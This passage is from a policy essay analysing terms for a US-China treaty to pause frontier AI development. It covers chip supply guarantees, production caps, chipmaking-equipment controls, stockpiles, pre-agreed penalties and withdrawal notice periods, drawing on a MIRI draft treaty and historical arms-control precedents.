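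A stronger version would lower the chance that a complying state loses its supplies. In the earlier example, that chance was 60% and a cheat's was 80%, so a $100 billion cut-off deterred only breakouts worth less than $20 billion. Suppose a guarantee lowered the complying state's risk to 10%, but the procedure for suspending supplies gave cheats more chances to escape and lowered their risk to 70%. The threat would then deter breakouts worth up to $60 billion, three times as much as before, even though suppliers had given up some of their freedom to punish.

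At Tarapur, India had bound itself to one supplier, whose legislature later changed the terms. That experience suggests a chip guarantee would be safer with several suppliers, each promising to fill an order if another stopped deliveries for political reasons. The United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to sign it. The United States would also have to exempt these deliveries from its foreign direct product rule, or American officials could still stop a Korean or Taiwanese sale. Congress could repeal that exemption however the treaty was drafted.

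A chip bank modeled on the fuel bank would be harder to run. The uranium in Kazakhstan can't be used in a bomb without much more enrichment, whereas an AI chip from a reserve could start training a model the day it arrived. MIRI's draft points to a partial remedy. With today's methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a bank could hand out chips with slow connections. That would work until somebody found a good way to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft would ban such research.

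A reserve of chips may not be very urgent. If a fifth of a country's chips wear out each year, a country that lost its supply would still have about 60% of its compute after two years, so it would have time to argue its case. A cutoff would affect chip factories much sooner because their lithography machines need regular servicing, so promising China parts and engineers would reassure it more than promising it chips.

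### A shared cap on advanced chips

Guaranteed sales would also let both countries accumulate compute, which would leave less time to respond if one of them broke the pause. MIRI's draft therefore allows its governing council to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit should leave room to replace old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications".

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips. If a fifth of them wear out each year, a cap of roughly four million new chips a year would keep the total steady. If the world made ten million a year, as assumed earlier, the total would grow by about 30% in the first year. The cap would have to be set in computing power rather than number of chips, because each generation of chips is more powerful, and it would need to come down if better methods made each chip more useful.

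Dividing the four million chips a year is the difficult part. In a simplified case, only the United States and China have chips, and the American stock is seven times the Chinese one. If each country may replace only the chips that wear out, the United States gets 3.5 million a year and China gets 500,000, so China stays behind for as long as the pause lasts. If each gets two million, their stocks become equal within five years. In Gan's model, equal compute made the response window too short for a pause to start. If the model is right, the equal split that Beijing would find fair would also make cheating easiest to get away with.

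The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had this problem. It allowed Japan three tonnes of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan demanded parity in the 1930s, did not get it, and left. A cap might last longer if the shares moved towards equality on a fixed timetable, slowly enough for inspection to improve. China would then have a reason to stay for the larger share it would get in later years, but the United States would have more reason to leave as its advantage shrank.

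The draft permits a cap but doesn't require one. It gives no number and leaves the decision to a council that includes both the United States and China. Companies from Nvidia to SK Hynix would lobby against a cap. Governments had a similar power during the 1959 coal crisis and chose not to use it. Negotiators who think the cap is essential would do better to write the initial limit into the treaty.

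### Factories and lithography machines

MIRI's draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. No equipment sale is presumed approved, even between members. The council must approve each one by consensus, after weighing the risk that the buyer will divert the machine or leave the agreement.

A state that withdrew from the treaty would benefit longer from a chip factory than from a stock of chips, because AI chips last only a few years while a factory goes on producing them. The MIRI researchers worry most about a country that joins, builds an AI chip supply chain with other members' help, and then withdraws. A state that bought 500,000 chips a year for five years and then left would have at most 2.5 million chips, and nearly all of them would be worn out five years later. If it had instead spent those years equipping a factory that makes 500,000 chips a year,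 it could replace every chip that failed for as long as it could keep the machines running.

This rule addresses the problem that a pause gives the follower time to catch up in hardware, but it also binds the leader. Since the council decides by consensus, China could block ASML from sending machines to TSMC's factories in Arizona, just as the United States could block sales to SMIC. Giving China a veto over America's insurance against an invasion of Taiwan is probably the hardest concession in the article. Without that veto, though, China would be accepting a freeze on itself alone. The Carter administration faced the same complaint when it asked other countries to forgo plutonium fuel, and it suspended America's own plans to use it partly in response.

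The rule has two gaps. First, it lets members freely sell each other equipment for advanced chips other than AI chips, but SMIC makes AI processors on the same DUV machines that print ordinary chips. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on which equipment list includes those machines. Second, the rule controls sales, so it would do little about machines that China builds and installs at home. The draft's inspections and research ban would still apply, but no term caps the number of factories. A treaty could add a cap by requiring companies to declare planned chip factories, as European steelmakers had to declare their investments, and letting the council reject the plans.

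China would have little reason to accept a limit on factories without a guarantee of supply. Belfield agrees that withholding chips encourages states to build their own supply chains, but argues that today's export controls already do that and that self-sufficiency is years or decades away. This is a fair defence of his plan, but in a long pause, self-sufficiency would matter even if it were a decade away.

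A fair bargain would also have to cover minerals, or China's power to retaliate would fade while America's did not. A ban on new American gallium refineries is unlikely, but China might accept compensation, such as slower limits on its own factories or a promise that American buyers will keep getting a share of their magnets from China.

### Declared stockpiles

Importers of nuclear fuel could withstand an embargo because they had years of fuel in stock. Stocks make a state less worried about being cut off wrongly, but they also protect it when the cut-off is justified. Extra AI chips can be used to train a model, so MIRI's draft puts them on a register and controls where they go. Stockpiling spare parts and gallium only delays the penalty, since they can't be used for training on their own.

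A treaty could therefore allow a declared reserve of parts and minerals and limit its size. The reserve would need to last at least as long as a state needs to clear its name. Under MIRI's draft, a government has five days to answer an accusation and must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, but a contested case could easily take three months. The reserve would also need to run out early enough for the penalty to hurt within the response window. If a secret project needs twelve months to gain a decisive lead, a state with two years of spare parts would finish before the penalty hurt. A reserve of perhaps four to six months would meet both requirements. A shorter response window would leave less room for a safe reserve.

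Inspectors could check stocks of large machine parts against ASML's delivery records, but they could not do the same for minerals. A year's supply of gallium for American factories would fit in a block of a little over three cubic metres, which any government could hide. Declaring mineral stocks would therefore show goodwill but provide little assurance, and each side should assume that the other has more than it admits.

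### Penalties agreed in advance

After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada stopped its nuclear supplies at once, the United States took years to stop, and France took over as a supplier. India also denied that it had broken any rule. A pause agreement could specify in advance what counts as a violation, what suppliers must withhold, and what would restore supplies. For example, suppliers might suspend chip deliveries to a state that refused entry to inspectors. If a state was proven to have carried out a training run above the limit, they might also stop servicing its chipmaking machines. Both would resume on stated conditions. The agreement would also forbid members to restrict these goods and services for any other reason, so that a tariff dispute could not interrupt chip deliveries promised to a complying state.

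This should make states expect to lose more by cheating and less by complying. It could fail because the parties judge their own compliance. MIRI's draft lets its council order extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on the council, where the United States and China both sit, so either country, if accused, could block the inspection needed to prove a violation.

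The World Trade Organization has avoided such vetoes since 1995 by having rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. But the United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 a losing country has been able to stall a ruling by appealing to a court that has too few judges to hear the case. Automatic penalties are harder to block than penalties that need a vote, but a great power that dislikes the results can still disable the process that imposes them.

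Mistakes can also trigger an automatic penalty. If inspectors misread a power surge and deliveries stop the next day, the treaty has caused the wrongful cut-off it was meant to prevent. Starting with measures that are easy to undo, such as withholding rented computing power, would limit the damage.

None of these terms would make the Netherlands or Taiwan punish the United States. Advance agreement might help a little, since a Dutch minister could point to a legal duty instead of choosing to defy an ally. But Washington would still have leverage over ASML. China's most credible penalty for an American violation would still be restricting exports of its own minerals, so the treaty should list those too.

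### Leaving the agreement

A state that no longer wants to pause can cheat or give notice that it is leaving, and the treaty's withdrawal terms affect which it chooses. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how comparable treaties end, including the main nuclear arms treaties, the 1922 naval treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies in advance the conditions that would show its purpose had been achieved, and most set out only how a dissatisfied member may leave.

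Members have both used and ignored these withdrawal clauses. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind, and left in 2003, although many members don't recognise the withdrawal. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, without invoking the withdrawal clause.

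Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required more notice than that.

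The four-month figure is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the limit and has just started building the data centre to house them. Members would need to be free of the agreement before that country finished. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site, which would draw as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, is due to take twelve. Finke notes that this assumes members could neither prevent nor foresee the chip purchase, and would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of carrying out such a training run.

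The supply chain affects whether that assumption holds. If inspectors follow every new chip and suppliers refuse non-members, an outsider can't assemble a frontier data centre in four months because it can't get the chips. Members could then safely accept a longer notice period. The table shows how much difference it makes what a state already has when it gives notice, assuming it waits four months before starting to build.

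| What the departing state has | Time to prepare after leaving | Total from notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in working data centres | Almost none | About 4 months |
| Chips but no buildings | 4 to 12 months | 8 to 16 months |
| Willing suppliers but no advanced chip factory | About 4½ years, as for TSMC in Arizona | Nearly 5 years |
| No chips and no supply chain | A decade or more, by MIRI's estimate | More than a decade |

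The United States and China are both in the first row. A chip industry takes years to build, which would limit how fast either country could expand after leaving, but not how soon it could start. The naval treaty gave its members much more warning. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and did not commission the *Yamato*, a battleship that would have exceeded the treaty's size limit, until December 1941.

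MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other members could still act against it afterwards, by force as a last resort. It is hard to imagine either great power dismantling its chip industry because it had decided to leave a treaty. Refusing to sell a machine is much easier than taking it back, so the strict rule on equipment sales makes more sense.

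Under harsh exit terms, a government that would lose its data centres by giving notice may prefer to cheat or never to sign. Finke likewise warns that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A short notice period makes honest withdrawal more attractive. Inspectors would remain on site for those four months, whereas a secret breakout would give no warning.

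The MIRI researchers mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several members to keep working. Governments could also put the main data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member withdrew. Any of these measures would extend the warning time from months to years. But a state that already fears losing its foreign chips would also be giving its rival the means to turn off the ones it has.
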